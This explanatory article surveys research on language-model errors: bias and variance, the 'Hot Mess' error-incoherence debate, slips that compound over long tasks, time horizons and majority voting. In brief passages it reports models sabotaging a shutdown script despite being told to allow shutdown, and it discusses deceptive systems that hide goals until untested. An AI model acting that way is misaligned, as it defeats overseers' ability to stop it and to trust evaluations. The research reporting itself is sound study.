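These figures count every wrong answer, including those that come from a slip or a firmly held false belief, so they do not measure guessing alone. Refusals can also mislead. Some newer models scored lower than their predecessors in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, which suggests that they probably still store many of the missing facts but decline to state them.

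## Measuring how much of a model's error is repeated

Follow-up questions test whether a model that answered wrongly has the relevant knowledge. A tester can also ask the model the same question many times and count how often it repeats the wrong answer. Researchers summarise the results by dividing error into bias and variance. Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one, as when a bathroom scale always reads two kilos too high. Variance is how much the answers differ from each other, as when a scale gives a different reading every time.

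### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Take a question with two options, and score a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If a model answers correctly with probability p, its average score is p, which falls short of a perfect score by 1 − p. Using squared distances,

squared bias = (1 − p)²

variance = p(1 − p)

error = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p) = 1 − p

The error is the chance of a wrong answer. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error. For a whole test, it is the sum of the questions' variances divided by the sum of their errors.

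The hypothetical model A, which is right 90 per cent of the time on every question, has a variance of 0.09 and an error of 0.10, so its error-incoherence is 0.9. Model B never changes its answer to a question, so its variance and error-incoherence are both 0.

On two-option questions, error-incoherence is the chance that the model answers correctly if we pick one of its wrong answers at random and ask that question again.

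### The "Hot Mess" experiments

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) introduced error-incoherence to study how a very capable AI might fail. Many researchers worry that such an AI will competently pursue a goal its makers did not intend. It would then fail the same way each time, so most of its error would be bias. An AI that is a "hot mess" would fail differently each time, so most of its error would be variance. The paper gives the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry.

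The models tested were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of open models, all from 2025. The tasks included two multiple-choice tests, GPQA (difficult science questions) and MMLU (general knowledge). The models were also asked to fix bugs in real software (SWE-Bench) and to answer questions about their own safety, such as how they would react to being disconnected. Every question had at least 30 samples. On the multiple-choice tests, these came from ten different sets of example questions placed before the real one, with three samples per set, so the variance reflects changes in the prompt as well as chance.

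Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning on all of these tasks. Models reason longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain the increase. Hägele and colleagues therefore split each GPQA question's samples into a shorter and a longer half. Accuracy was similar in both, but error-incoherence was clearly higher in the longer half. The same happened on SWE-Bench when they split the attempts by the number of actions the model took.

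When Hägele and colleagues raised the limit on reasoning, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. So longer reasoning itself may not cause the incoherence. Instead, a model whose reasoning has gone wrong may write more before it answers.

Model size had mixed effects on error-incoherence. Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate on MMLU questions of every difficulty. Their error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest. Hägele and colleagues call the trend on the hardest questions noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models followed a similar pattern, while Meta's Llama 3 models showed no rise on the hardest MMLU questions.

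In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Each network then took 2,048 steps of its own from each of thousands of new starting points. Larger networks finished closer to the lowest point, but bias fell much faster with size than variance did. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. However, the networks always chose the most probable next token, so the variance came from the different starting points. The result is therefore poor evidence about scattered errors, because a network that made an error from one starting point would presumably repeat it every time it started there.

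The last experiment tested whether averaging several answers helps. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question, with every answer giving a probability for each option. They averaged the answers in groups of E, for E up to 32, and compared the averages. Variance fell in proportion to 1/E and bias did not change. This is what theory predicts, because averaging pulls the answers towards their mean without moving the mean. Averaging ten of model A's answers would cut its variance from 0.09 to 0.009 and leave its squared bias at 0.01, so its total error would fall from 0.10 to 0.019. Model B's error would stay at 0.10. (Voting, which picks the most frequent answer, works differently.)

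In a small test in *PromptNCE* (2026), averaging repeated answers barely helped because most of the error was bias. A model ranked 50 pairs of words ten times by how strongly people associate them. The rankings correlated at 0.86 with one another but only at about 0.43 with the truth. Averaging all ten raised the correlation with the truth to 0.44.

### A ratio that can rise as errors fall

Error-incoherence is a share of a model's error, so it can rise when the model improves. Suppose a model takes 100 two-option questions. It is always right on 70, always wrong on ten, and right 80 per cent of the time on the other 20. It makes 14 errors on average and has an error-incoherence of 0.23. Its successor is always right on the ten as well, and right 90 per cent of the time on the 20. The successor averages only two errors and gets the 20 wrong half as often, yet its error-incoherence is 0.9.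 The share of errors that were careless rose in the same way among Clements's pupils.

The formula behind the main multiple-choice results has a further problem because it uses logarithms of probabilities instead of squared distances, and its "average" answer is a geometric mean. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) show in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* that when each sample is a single choice, this mean puts nearly all its weight on the model's most frequent answer. If that answer is right, the bias almost vanishes and the formula counts nearly all the error as variance, however rare the errors are. They illustrate this with invented sets of nine answers to a three-option question. The last column below applies the squared-error formula to the same answers.

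| Nine answers | Error-incoherence, logarithmic formula | Error-incoherence, squared-error formula |
|---|---|---|
| 8 right, 1 wrong | 1.000 | 0.89 |
| 1 right, 8 with the same wrong answer | 0.125 | 0.11 |
| 4 right, 3 with one wrong answer, 2 with the other | 0.997 | 0.58 |
| 3 for each option, as if guessing | 0.940 | 0.50 |

With the logarithmic formula, a model that is right eight times out of nine gets the maximum incoherence score, higher than a model that answers at random. Hägele and colleagues report that both formulas gave the same overall trends, so the problem affects the size of the scores more than their trends. But with either formula, the score can rise as a model gets more accurate.

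This matters most for the claim about model size. Graham and colleagues applied four simpler measures to the same data: the variety of answers, how often two samples disagree, how often a sample differs from the model's usual answer, and how often the model fails a question it usually gets right. On both GPQA and the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in each of the three families. Larger models therefore changed their answers less often, even where variance made up a larger share of their error.

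Faulty answer keys may also distort the trend on easy questions, because Hägele and colleagues assume that every key is correct. When a strong model disagrees with a wrong key, the formula counts the disagreement as pure bias, which lowers the model's error-incoherence.

The finding about reasoning length is harder to dismiss. Models were less accurate on the questions they reasoned about longest, so the ratio should have fallen on those questions if it only reflected accuracy, but it rose.

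But even comparing attempts at the same question doesn't show what causes the rise. A short argument may plausibly lead to only one or two of the options, while a longer one can be made to support any of them. Longer attempts would then end in more varied answers because of the question, whichever model was answering.

### What the ratio says about danger

Critics have also disputed what error-incoherence implies about the risks of advanced AI. The blog post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* describes a hypothetical model with a variance of a thousandth and a bias of a millionth. Nearly all of the model's error is variance, but according to the post, this is no reason to conclude that it would not pursue harmful goals. Conversely, a broken program that gives the same answer to everything would have an error-incoherence of 0.

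Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, replied that the imagined model would be in a much better position than one with the opposite mix. If it pursued a goal it wasn't trained to pursue, that goal would probably differ between copies of the model and change over time. Sohl-Dickstein added that AI companies work to reduce total error but not to change the mix, so it is worth asking what the remaining failures will look like.

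The reply makes sense for comparing models with the same total error, but not models whose totals differ. A model that is wrong 20 per cent of the time with an error-incoherence of 0.9 has a squared bias of 0.02. One that is wrong 1 per cent of the time with an error-incoherence of 0 has a squared bias of 0.01. The second model has fewer repeated errors, as well as fewer errors in total, even though all its errors repeat. Anyone worried about consistent failures should therefore look at the amount of bias before its share.

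Another objection in the post is that the research leaves out deceptive systems, which behave well until they can act on a hidden goal. Sohl-Dickstein answered that such a system would count as biased because it would consistently reach an outcome nobody wanted. That is right by definition, but a system that behaves perfectly whenever it is tested shows no error, so in practice a tester can't measure its bias.

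Hägele and colleagues also report, alongside their experiments, a survey that Sohl-Dickstein published in 2023. Five people ranked 60 animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, meaning how consistently they pursue a single set of goals. The more intelligent ones tended to rank as less coherent. The post's writer replies that the survey shows, if anything, that coherence in this sense is unrelated to the ability to cause harm.

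On model size, the two sides ended up closer to agreement. The post points out that on four of the five groups of questions, error-incoherence fell as Gemma 3 models got larger. Sohl-Dickstein thought the balance of evidence depended on how one weighs the experiments, but conceded that the original blog summary had been hasty and partly sloppy. The revised version calls the relationship with intelligence inconsistent and the finding about long tasks the most robust. In a comment under the post, one of the researchers suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name for what they had measured.

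### Newer models

Graham and colleagues also tested 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, up to Claude Fable 5, on 175 short questions. They drew 20 samples for each question and had another model, Claude Opus 4.8, group the answers into positions that no one could sincerely hold at once. On average the models took 1.06 positions per question. Depending on the model, all the answers to a question took the same position for 71 to 94 per cent of the questions.

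They had chosen the questions to exclude two sources of variation that aren't necessarily errors. One is ambiguity. In other researchers' earlier experiment, models often sabotaged a script that would have shut them down before they finished a task, even though they had been told to allow the shutdown. The sabotage largely stopped once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority over the task, so the samples had probably varied because the instructions were unclear. The other source is indifference. Models forced to say which country's citizens they would save give varying answers, but when researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time.

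Their results suggest that some of the inconsistency in earlier studies came from the questions. The experiments did not test the claim about long reasoning, because the questions were short and the models used little or no reasoning.

*MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on a more practical task, answering questions that mortgage lenders ask about applicants' bank statements. Each combination of question and answer came with two different sets of documents, to check whether a model that failed with one set also failed with the other. GPT-5.5 was 6.8 times as likely to get the second set wrong when it had got the first wrong as when it had got the first right, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was 10.7 times as likely. Toles and colleagues conclude that the overwhelming majority of errors come from false beliefs rather than chance.

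That conclusion is too strong, because errors can also cluster when some questions are harder than others. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of error on each of 80 questions and a 60 per cent chance on each of the other 20, and its errors are otherwise independent. A question it got wrong with the first set of documents would then be almost nine times as likely to be wrong with the second as a question it got right, even though the model holds no fixed belief about any of them.

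Reading a model's working gives better evidence of false beliefs. Toles and colleagues examined 36 of Gemini's wrong answers and attributed eight to missing knowledge of the field. For example, Gemini assumed that every wire transfer is international. That error would recur with any set of documents that included a domestic transfer. It would also need a different fix from an isolated misreading of a statement.

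### Repeated slips and scattered ignorance

Slips that repeat add to bias, and misunderstandings that produce varying errors add to variance. These are the two neglected cells of the two-by-two table, and because of them, bias is not a clean measure of misunderstanding, nor variance of slips.

Some slips are almost always the same when they recur. *Practice in Text, Act in Pixels* (2026) studied small models that read text from pictures of computer screens. When a model misread the same text twice, it gave the same wrong reading 98.9 per cent of the time, compared with 45.6 per cent in a control where errors occurred independently. If the model can read the same characters elsewhere, these errors are slips, yet they would count almost entirely as bias.

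Models also repeat their errors when tracing tangled paths in a picture. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), models had to output a sequence of eight colours for each picture. When two runs of the same model both failed on a picture, they gave the same wrong sequence between 42 per cent (Kimi-K3) and 74 per cent (GLM-4.6V) of the time. With so many possible sequences, chance could hardly produce that much agreement. The errors could come from slips in tracing or an inability to trace, and don't necessarily mean that the models misunderstood the task.

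Errors in addition suggest a possible cause of such repetition. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models to add pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors came from carrying a 1 when a column came to 9, or failing to carry when a column came to 10. These errors looked like independent accidents, with the same small chance of failure in every such column. GPT-5 more often shifted one of the numbers sideways, so that the columns were misaligned.

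GPT-5 receives long numbers in tokens of three digits, with any one or two left over in a final token. It was noticeably more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three. Its shifting errors therefore seem to depend on the length of the numbers, which stays the same when someone repeats the sum. If so, a shifting error is more likely to recur than a carrying error, and more of it would count as bias, although both are slips in a model that knows how to add. Bie and colleagues tested new numbers each time, so this prediction still needs a direct test.

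Variance can also come from ignorance. A model that guesses blindly among three options has no relevant knowledge, like Clements's pupil John with fractions, but its error-incoherence in the nine-answer example is 0.94 by the logarithmic formula. None of its errors are slips, so the 0.94 can't be read as the proportion of its errors that are slips.

Even scattered errors by capable models can have different causes. The blog post *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* describes an agent that loses track of an instruction it received much earlier, one that fails to look up something it could easily have found, and one that has all the information but weighs it wrongly. Losing track of an instruction is a slip if the agent understood it, while weighing the information wrongly is closer to a conceptual error. The post predicts that lost instructions explain most of the increase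 in scattered errors on long tasks, and proposes repeating the instruction just before the decision to see whether the error disappears. This prediction has no experimental support yet, but the proposed test would at least check whether the agent has the relevant knowledge, which sampling the same question again doesn't do.

A high score is still useful if it is calculated with the squared-error formula. Blind guessing scores 0.5 on that formula, however many options there are, and spreading answers across only the wrong options scores lower. So a score of 0.9, like model A's, is good evidence of knowledge, but a score near 0, like model B's, doesn't show what caused the errors.

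## How slips accumulate in long tasks

When each step of a task builds on the one before, a single slip can spoil the whole result, whereas on a test of separate questions it loses only one mark. A slip rate too small to notice on such a test can therefore keep a model from finishing a long calculation or a large program.

### From step accuracy to task length

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, its slips are independent, and it never corrects one. It gets two steps right with probability p × p, and t steps with probability p^t. To find how long a task it can complete with probability s, set p^t equal to s and take logarithms:

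t = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Step accuracy | Steps completed with 50% probability | With 80% probability | With 99% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

If a model slips a tenth as often, it can complete tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that short tests can hide progress. A model whose accuracy per step improves from 99.5 to 99.9 per cent gains less than half a mark on a test of 100 questions, but its chance of completing 500 steps without error rises from 8 to 61 per cent.

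The formula also covers conceptual errors that ruin the task, but these are less likely to be independent, because a model that misunderstands one kind of step will probably go wrong whenever that kind of step comes up.

### Adding up numbers from a list

Sinha and colleagues tested whether models fail at long tasks even when told exactly what to do. They gave each model a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. On every turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The dictionary supplied the knowledge and the words supplied the plan, so the task tested only execution. The models had to give each total immediately, without written reasoning.

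All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 per cent chance of getting through 15 turns without an error. With a constant accuracy of 99 per cent per step, it would have had about a 50 per cent chance of getting through 69. The models were also nearly perfect when they only had to look up numbers or add two numbers, so most of their errors were probably slips in keeping track of the total.

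Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues judged each turn by whether the model had correctly updated its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so one mistake did not automatically count again on later turns. The fall could have come from the conversation's growing length or from the mistakes in it. To separate these causes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, varied how many of these were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

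Both explanations were right. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when all the earlier answers were correct, and it fell further as more of them were wrong. Very large models such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect after a correct history but still did worse after a flawed one. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. They attribute it to the way language models learn to continue a text with whatever is most likely to come next, which in a text full of errors is likely to be more errors.

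However, self-conditioning can't explain why Qwen3-32B failed so early, because it begins only after the first error, which already counts as failure. Self-conditioning matters more in tasks where a model could recover from a slip, because one slip makes others more likely before the model can correct the first.

Written reasoning removed the effect in Qwen3 models trained to reason before they answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Prompting Gemma 3 models to think step by step did not remove it. The Qwen3 models' training may explain the difference, or deleting their reasoning after each turn may have helped. Models that didn't reason also improved when they could see only the most recent turns. This works for a running total, where only the latest figure matters, but many tasks depend on information from much earlier.

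Reasoning also let models carry out more steps in one turn. Even the largest models tested could not reliably add up more than six numbers from the dictionary without it. Among the 2025 models that used reasoning, at 80 per cent accuracy, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. The formula implies that GPT-5 slipped about once in 9,800 steps and Gemini about once in 540.

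Self-conditioning may affect more realistic work too. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed attempts by AI agents and estimated that the failures resembled self-conditioning in 20 per cent of cases on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33 per cent on WebShop (online shopping) and 48 per cent on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). These rough figures include agents that blamed a failure on the wrong cause and planned accordingly, which is closer to a conceptual error than to a slip.

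### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Researchers disagree about whether models fail long puzzles because they can't reason or because they slip. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made larger or smaller. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg to hold disks along the way. Only one disk can move at a time, and a larger disk can't go on a smaller one. Five disks need at least 31 moves and eight need 255. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the puzzle almost every time with five disks and almost never with eight. The other models collapsed in a similar way, and as the puzzles neared the size at which they failed, they began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. The researchers, most of them at Apple, concluded that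 the models had not developed a general ability to solve such problems.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, attributed the failures to the test. Some of the River Crossing puzzles, in which a boat must carry people across a river under certain rules, were impossible to solve, but the models still lost marks for failing them. In the Tower of Hanoi, some models had cut their lists of moves short "to avoid making this too long". Lawsen also asked several models for a program to print the 15-disk solution, and nearly all the programs were correct, although there were only a few trials.

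Shojaee and colleagues later dropped the impossible puzzles and all towers of more than 12 disks. The objection about length doesn't explain the remaining results. By Lawsen's own estimate, the models had room to write out the moves for 12 disks, but most collapsed before nine. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. A preference for short answers might explain why a model would stop at that point, but not why it would make an illegal move.

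The best evidence for slips comes from another experiment by Shojaee and colleagues, who gave the models the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi. The models did no better, and the same happened with Checker Jumping, a puzzle about swapping two rows of pieces. If the models had lacked only the method, supplying it should have helped. Shojaee and colleagues infer that models are poor at following logical steps, while Sinha and colleagues infer that the models had the right plan but failed to execute it. The two groups largely agree about what went wrong but differ on whether reliable execution is part of reasoning.

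In the Tower of Hanoi, most errors look like slips, because the models made dozens of correct moves before the first wrong one. The programs are weaker evidence, since the puzzle is a standard programming exercise and a model could have memorised the code.

A constant slip rate doesn't fit the results, though. If Claude solved the five-disk puzzle 95 per cent of the time, the formula gives it about a 66 per cent chance with eight disks, but its actual success rate was close to zero. Each move must have become harder as the puzzle grew. Claude also went wrong sooner with 12 disks, before move 50, than with ten, where it got past move 100.

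Shojaee and colleagues tested random sampling as a possible source of slips by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature 0, which removes it. The model still collapsed, and did so slightly earlier in the Tower of Hanoi. This shows that random sampling was not the main cause of the collapse, but it doesn't rule out slips, since human slips such as calling the white of an egg the yolk aren't random word choices either.

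In River Crossing, by contrast, Claude failed with only three pairs of people. That puzzle takes 11 moves, and Claude made its first error after about four. Slips would have to be very frequent to ruin such a short solution so often, so the model more likely had no workable plan, which would be a conceptual error. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that models have seen few examples of the larger versions of this puzzle.

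They also defend not letting models run programs, comparing it to a mathematics exam where students must integrate by hand. That is reasonable if the aim is to study the model's own reasoning, but someone who only needs the moves would do better to ask for a program that generates them.

### Splitting a task into single steps

If long histories cause slips, one remedy is to give the model a single step at a time. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that used this method to solve a Tower of Hanoi puzzle of more than a million moves. Each call to the model handled one move. The system discarded answers that seemed unreliable and chose each move by a vote among several samples. Without such checks, even a 50 per cent chance of finishing would require fewer than one slip in 1.4 million moves.

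The method works less well when some steps are much harder than others. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, gave models the best strategy for the Tower of Hanoi and for Checker Jumping, then asked for one move at a time. Each model saw only the current position, so it could not notice or undo an earlier mistake. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini had an error rate of 8 per cent or less on every move. In Checker Jumping, it was almost perfect on most moves, but in the larger puzzles it got a few moves wrong more than half the time.

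An average hides such steps. Suppose a task has 199 steps that a model always gets right and one that it gets right one time in 20. The model's average accuracy per step is above 99.5 per cent, so the formula predicts a 39 per cent chance of success, but the real chance is 5 per cent. Voting on each step doesn't help if most of the votes are for the same wrong answer.

Hard steps can also matter more than a task's length. Working one move at a time, GPT-5.2 never solved Checker Jumping with 13 pieces on each side, which takes 195 moves, but solved it 36 per cent of the time with 14, which takes 224. The hard steps mostly differed between models, so they were not simply the puzzle's most difficult positions.

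In Pushkin and Abbé's own method, the model first gives several independent answers for each step. If they all agree, the move is accepted. If they don't, the model works out the next eight moves from both the current position and the previous one, and the two sequences are compared at the disputed step. This raised GPT-5.2's success rate to 100 per cent with 13 to 16 pieces a side and 80 per cent with 17. With 12 pieces, o4-mini's success rate rose from 0 to 56 per cent.

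Looking ahead made the models more accurate on their hardest steps, although it gave them no new information about the rules or the strategy. That suggests many of the errors were repeated slips. But the method looks ahead only when the first answers differ, so it would accept a wrong move that the model gave every time. Catching such an error requires an outside check, such as a program that encodes the rules.

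### Time horizons

Most real tasks don't divide neatly into steps, so METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. A two-hour horizon refers to the time a skilled person would take, and models usually work much faster than that.

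METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), put the longest horizon of any public model at 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour. The report found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

Someone who needs a model to succeed far more than half the time has to plan for tasks much shorter than its 50 per cent horizon. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the step-accuracy formula to METR's earlier results, with minutes of human work in place of steps. If the risk of failure is the same in every minute, the 80 per cent horizon is about a third of the 50 per cent horizon, and the 99 per cent horizon is about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured a 50 per cent horizon of 59 minutes and an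 80 per cent horizon of 15 minutes, a little under the predicted 19. On the same assumption, a 50 per cent horizon of 27 hours would give a 99 per cent horizon of 23 minutes. METR doesn't report 99 per cent horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

Ord now thinks the risk falls as a task goes on, rather than staying constant. Zhao (2026) quotes this newer view in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, but shows that METR's curves can't establish it. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1 per cent risk of failure at each step and the other half a 10 per cent risk. The overall success rate falls by 37 per cent over the first ten steps, 25 per cent over the next ten and 17 per cent over the ten after that. The risk seems to decline, although it is constant within every task, because the attempts that haven't yet failed are increasingly those at easy tasks.

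Repeated attempts at the same task help to separate these effects. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Although its horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes falls within this range, the outcome of most of these tasks was not a matter of chance. Trying again would help only on the tasks with mixed results, and accumulated random slips can't easily explain the tasks it always failed.

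Zhao used such repeated attempts to estimate how the risk changes within a task. For five leading models in METR's older data, the results are evidence against a constant or falling risk, but in the newer data they depend on how METR obtained the human times. We would expect the risk to rise if errors led to further errors. However, Zhao warns that the same pattern could appear if human time is only a loose guide to how hard a task is for a model.

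Evidence suggests that the time a task takes people is only a loose guide to its difficulty for AI models. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for models than two-minute tasks, but that difficulty rose steadily beyond 30 minutes. The human times are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler calculates that a systematic error in them could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but would change the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. The speed of improvement is therefore better established than the length of task a model can complete, and neither figure gives the chance that a model will complete a particular task.

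## Voting across samples and across models

Voting across samples can often correct an error that changes from one sample to the next. The usual method is self-consistency, which Wang and colleagues introduced in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). The user prompts a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, then draws several samples. A program ignores the reasoning, counts the answers and returns the most frequent one. The method needs no extra training or answer key, and it improved the results of all four language models in the original experiments.

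### When the most frequent answer is right

Voting works only if the right answer is the most frequent one. The hypothetical model A, which is right 90 per cent of the time on every question, gives at least three right answers out of five 99.1 per cent of the time:

0.9⁵ + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² = 0.991

The three terms are the chances of five, four and three right answers. Model B always gets the same ten questions in 100 wrong. Its five votes on any question are identical, so its accuracy stays at 90 per cent.

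If a model usually gets a question wrong, the effect of voting depends on how its wrong answers are spread. The table assumes that ties are broken at random.

| | One sample right | Vote of five right |
|---|---|---|
| Any question put to model A | 90% | 99.1% |
| Two options, with the wrong one more likely | 40% | 31.7% |
| Four options, with wrong answers spread evenly over three | 40% | 51% |
| Four options, blind guessing | 25% | 25% |

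The second and third rows start from the same accuracy, but voting lowers it in the second and raises it in the third. In the third row, each wrong option gets only 20 per cent of the samples, so the right answer is the most common at 40 per cent. With more votes, accuracy would fall towards zero in the second row and rise towards 100 per cent in the third.

*Odds Law* (2026) proves a general result for majority votes. For samples from one model on two-option questions, it implies that as votes are added, the vote's error rate approaches the share of questions on which a single sample is right less than half the time. That share is zero for model A and 10 per cent for model B, and adding votes does not reduce it.

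Whether voting removes an error therefore depends on how the error recurs, whatever its cause. Voting removes model A's scattered slips, but it can't remove a repeated slip, such as always writing 54 for 7 times 8 in one particular multiplication, and it can't help a model that guesses blindly. Averaging also left bias unchanged in the experiment by Hägele and colleagues. But averaging never increases the expected squared error, whereas voting can make a model consistently wrong on a question it sometimes answered correctly.

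### How often voting backfires

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often voting lowers accuracy on a question. The tests ran two small models from 2024, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. A vote of 64 samples was less accurate than a single sample on 56.6 per cent of the questions for Qwen and 65.7 per cent for Llama. Yet voting raised Qwen's overall accuracy from 34.2 to 36.9 per cent and Llama's from 27.3 to 31.3 per cent.

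Overall accuracy could rise because the average gain was larger than the average loss. If a model gets a question right in 10 per cent of samples, voting can lower its accuracy on that question by only 10 points. Voting can add 60 points on a question it gets right in 40 per cent of samples, provided its wrong answers are well spread. The high backfire rates also reflect how hard the test was for these models, which got only about a third of the questions right. Voting can backfire on far fewer questions when a model is usually right.

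Knowing in advance which questions to vote on would help. Someone with the answer key could have raised Qwen's accuracy to 48.6 per cent by choosing the best number of samples for each question, though part of that gain comes from using the same samples to choose the number and to score the result. One rule that Bahuguna tried without the key accepted the most common answer among eight samples if at least six agreed on it, and otherwise took a vote of 64. It scored 36.8 per cent, almost the same as always voting.

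The probability the model gave its final letter was no better guide. When a Qwen sample disagreed with the most frequent answer, it typically still gave its own letter hundreds of millions of times the probability of any other. The written working had already settled the choice, so the letter's probability was weak evidence of whether that working was sound.

The reliability of voting also depends on how often wrong answers coincide. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured this as the chance that two randomly chosen wrong samples for the same question give the same answer. Suppose six of eight samples are wrong, four answering 12 and two answering 15. There are 6 × 5 = 30 ways to pick one wrong sample and then another, and the answers match in 4 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 14 of them, so the chance is about 0.47.

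Althoubi tested two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without written reasoning, so the reasoning could be varied while the model stayed the same. In all ten comparisons (two models on five tests), wrong answers were more likely to match each other when the model used reasoning. For the smaller model, the chance of a match rose from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA Diamond and from 0.14 to 0.26 on AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The increase also appeared when the analysis was limited to questions with at least two wrong samples in both modes, in all nine comparisons that had enough such questions. This is evidence against the explanation that reasoning leaves only the harder questions wrong and that wrong answers to harder questions match more often.

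One possible explanation is that a model catches some of its scattered slips while reasoning, so the remaining errors are mostly ones it would make every time. Althoubi did not test the cause, but this would fit the slight fall in error-incoherence that Hägele and colleagues saw in most models when they let them reason more.

More concentrated errors should make voting less useful, but reasoning also made errors rarer. With reasoning, the share of questions that the Qwen3 models got right in fewer than half their samples fell from 37 to 14 per cent. In a wider comparison of eight open models on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, voting over eight answers closed about a quarter of the gap to a perfect score, whether or not the models reasoned.

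Giving more weight to confident samples did not help either. Althoubi tried seven weighting methods with eight models on five tests, and none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain vote. The weighted and plain votes gave the same answer 98.5 per cent of the time.

### Agreement as a sign of confidence

Samples can also help a user decide whether to trust an answer. It seems reasonable to trust an answer that a model gives nine times out of ten more than one that wins by four votes to three. A program can simply count matching answers if they are numbers or multiple-choice options, but if they are in ordinary language, it first has to recognise that "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" mean the same thing.

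A measure called semantic entropy deals with this problem. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, credit the idea to Kuhn and colleagues in 2023. A program draws several answers and puts two of them in the same group if each implies the other. It then calculates how widely the answers are spread over the groups. In a simple version, where pₖ is the share of answers in group k,

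semantic entropy = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

If ten answers all mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If they split evenly between two meanings, it is 0.69, and if all ten mean different things, it is 2.30. A high value is a warning that the answer may be wrong.

Agreement among a model's samples is limited evidence that the answer they agree on is right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, July 2026) reported an audit based on 265,000 samples. For a graduate computer science course, 53 people had put questions from GPQA Diamond and AIME to three sizes of GPT-4.1, a 2025 model family, drawing 50 samples each time. Ding measured agreement as the share of samples that gave the most frequent answer. The rank correlation between that share and whether the answer was right ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

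On GPQA Diamond, the full-size GPT-4.1 gave the most consistent answers. At least 80 per cent of its samples agreed in 77 per cent of cases, but the agreed answer was wrong in 48 per cent of those cases. GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but slightly more accurate, so a rule that automatically accepted answers with at least 80 per cent agreement would have accepted more answers from the less accurate model.

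The course participants wrote their own prompts, and nobody recorded the exact versions of the models. Ding repeated the comparison with known versions on 48 questions, drawing 20 samples for each. The larger model's answers again agreed with each other more often but were no more accurate. The experiment was too small to show whether agreement was a less reliable guide to correctness for the larger model than for the smaller one.

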